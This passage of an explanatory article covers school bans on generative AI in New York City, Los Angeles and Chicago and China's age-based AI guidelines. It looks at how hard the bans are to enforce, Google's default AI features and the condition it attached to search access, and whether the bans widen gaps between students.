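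Some campaigners want New York to restrict high schools further. Martina Meijer, a fourth-grade teacher in the city, told Mills Rodrigo that teenagers are especially vulnerable because people rely on chatbots for free therapy. This is a strong argument against companion chatbots, which New York already bans in every grade, but it applies much less to 20 minutes a week of supervised maths practice.

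### AI inside ordinary software

In 2023, a district could block ChatGPT by blocking one website. Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor, thinks it may now be impossible to turn off generative AI for a whole school. Graphics programs such as Canva use it to suggest layouts. Translation tools, read-aloud tools and some predictive text also depend on it. In *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026), Lee says that districts announcing a ban probably mean they are turning off chatbots and tools that write essays or solve maths problems. He expects awkward cases where nobody is sure whether a program is allowed.

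Kelly Clancy, who leads the New York group Parents for AI Caution in Educational Spaces, says that giving up on a ban because AI is in everything is "a lazy argument." She has a point. A district can stop a reading program from talking to a seven-year-old without removing every trace of AI, and New York can do so through its contracts.

But Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026) reported that city officials had admitted having little hard data on how much AI schools were using. They also had not published the names of the 38 programs, so a teacher who opened a familiar program on the first day of school might not have known whether it was on the list.

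Google Search has been the hardest to restrict because it summarises results with AI by default. The Los Angeles school district first told students not to interact with the summaries, which are hard to avoid because they appear at the top of the page. It has since reportedly used another company's app to block the summaries.

In August 2026, Google switched on a Gemini feature in Google Classroom by default for many students under 18 at schools that already gave them access to its AI apps. Several administrators learned of this only afterwards. On 3 November, Google reversed the default and said AI in its education apps would stay off for school students unless an administrator turned it on, because schools should have control. But CBS News' *Google to end search access for schools that block its AI tools* reports that schools that leave the AI off will also lose Google Search.

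Mamdani joined critics who accused Google of pressuring schools to use AI. On 1 December, Merod (2026) reported in *How are schools responding to Google’s AI Search controversy?* that Gonez called the condition a "very cynical effort to really hold school districts hostage". Los Angeles said it was reviewing the announcement, according to Yu (2026) in *How will LAUSD respond to Google’s AI mandate?*.

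Brady's rule would require New York to give up any product whose AI it cannot turn off, and there is no obvious reason to exempt search engines. The youngest students could manage without one, but a 13-year-old researching a history project would need an alternative, and the district would have to check that the alternative's AI features could be turned off.

### Phones and homes

A state law already bans phones in schools, so New York can control more than its own laptops during the school day, but it has no such control after school. When a reporter asked Samuels about students who use AI at home to cheat, he said the policy would set limits in school, help teachers respond to outside use and start conversations with parents. He did not describe a new way to identify AI writing. Mamdani was equally general about classroom enforcement, saying he trusted principals, superintendents and teachers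 to follow the policy.

Los Angeles has no rule on what students do with their own devices. Its filter works on a personal laptop while the student is signed in with a district account, but the student can sign out.

Whether the bans can be enforced therefore depends on their aim. Restler's constituents wanted schools to stop giving AI to their children, and a district can do that because it chooses the software. But the bans will do very little to stop students from copying homework out of a chatbot at home, which is the use most likely to harm learning. They mainly remove supervised use in class.

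A ban can still make using chatbots at home slightly less attractive, because students no longer see them as a normal part of schoolwork and teachers cannot assign homework that requires them. Neither city has evidence on the size of this effect.

### Whether bans widen gaps

Another objection is that the moratorium will do the most harm to students with the least help at home. Suppose two 12-year-olds in the same Brooklyn class have a chatbot on their phones. One has a mother who uses AI at work and shows her how to ask for a hint and check the answer. The other figures out on his own that he can photograph a worksheet and copy the solution. Their school could have taught him the better method, but under the moratorium he may not hear about it until high school.

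An educator quoted in Education Week's *Google has made Gemini broadly available in K-12* (2026) argued that almost all of his students already had AI on their phones, so he thought the difference that mattered was which of them were learning to use it. In American surveys, poorer teenagers rely on chatbots for more of their schoolwork, which makes this concern more serious.

New York's main response is two lessons for high school students, totaling 90 minutes a year. One council member praised the city for also planning AI lessons for younger students, but Hidalgo (2026), in *NYC's DOE AI Ban?*, found no mention of them in the announcement. The moratorium does not prevent such lessons, since a class can discuss how chatbots make mistakes without using one.

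Janice Jackson, a former head of Chicago's schools, worries more about students with disabilities and English learners, who can benefit from technology that adapts lessons to their needs. New York's exceptions address much of this concern. But students whose disabilities haven't been formally recognised have no support plan that could include the software, and parents who know how to request a plan will probably get one sooner. Brady said teachers could suggest other helpful tools to the person who coordinates these plans at their school.

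Bans could also limit inequality. In the Sierra Leone trial, students who were already ahead gained most from AI lessons, and American schools in poorer areas have been slower to train their staff to use AI. Removing AI from every classroom could therefore stop one gap from growing at school while leaving another to grow at home. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. The second 12-year-old would be worst off if his school banned students from using AI and also taught them nothing about it, but a school can teach him about AI without giving him a chatbot.

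### China's age limits

New York City's rules on generative AI change between 8th and 9th grade, and those in Los Angeles used to change at age 13. In May 2025, China's education ministry issued national guidelines that set different limits for each stage of school.

Primary school students, mostly aged 6 to 12, may not use open-ended tools such as chatbots on their own, but a teacher may use them to support a lesson. Lower secondary students may explore AI in moderation, for example by checking whether a chatbot's reasoning is sound. Upper secondary students may use it for research projects that also draw on how the technology works. The guidelines tell students not to copy AI answers into homework or exams, and ask local authorities to list approved tools.

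Unlike New York's rule, the Chinese rule lets a 13-year-old use a chatbot in class if the school allows it. Chinese schools also teach much more about AI. Since September 2025, schools in Beijing have had to give every student at least eight hours of AI lessons a year, more than five times what New York requires in high school. The lessons also start at a much younger age than in New York.

National guidelines give parents and software companies one set of age limits, but they do not solve the problem of enforcement, because a ten-year-old in Beijing can borrow a parent's phone as easily as one in Los Angeles. American families have no equivalent guidelines. In August 2026, the US Department of Education said that decisions to limit devices in schools are ultimately local, so a family that moves between districts may find different rules.

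### Chicago and the next school year

The strictest proposal came from Chicago, where the nonprofit Illinois Families for Public Schools asked candidates in the November 2026 school board election to sign a pledge to push for a three-year ban on AI. *Should Chicago's school board ban AI for three years?* (Koumpilova, 2026) reports that the ban would apply to teachers as well as students, unlike the policies in New York and Los Angeles. The pledge also called for no screen time at school before third grade and for a chief privacy officer.

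Several candidates were signing the pledge by early September, but the election result is a poor guide to how the new board will vote on AI. Jessica Biggs won the board presidency, and Kelleher (2026), in *Chicago School Board Election Results*, described the outcome mainly as a setback for the Chicago Teachers Union. Chalkbeat reported in *Chicago just voted for its first elected school board* (2026) that groups that support school choice and oppose the union's influence had backed a majority of the likely winners. The 21 members take office in January 2027, according to WTTW News' *Meet the 21 Members of Chicago’s First-Ever Fully Elected Board of Education* (2026), so the new board cannot impose a ban before then.

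A three-year ban would give researchers more time, but it would also last through several generations of AI models. Mamdani gave a similar reason for choosing one year instead of the two that campaigners wanted, saying the city could extend or amend the policy once it had seen the results.

The April report may have few results to draw on. The moratorium covers every student through 8th grade at once, so the city cannot compare them with similar students who use AI in class, and it does not know how much those students used AI before the moratorium. The report will also come out before the school year ends. For the high school pilots, the city was still developing what it called a "limited evaluation plan", and the AI Moratorium Coalition has complained that the policy lacks measures for judging the tools.

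The pilots could still produce useful evidence. If more classes apply than the city has places for, it could choose among them by lottery and give every class that applied the same test at the end of the year, taken without AI. If it picks the most enthusiastic schools instead, a good result in April may only show that those schools were already doing well.
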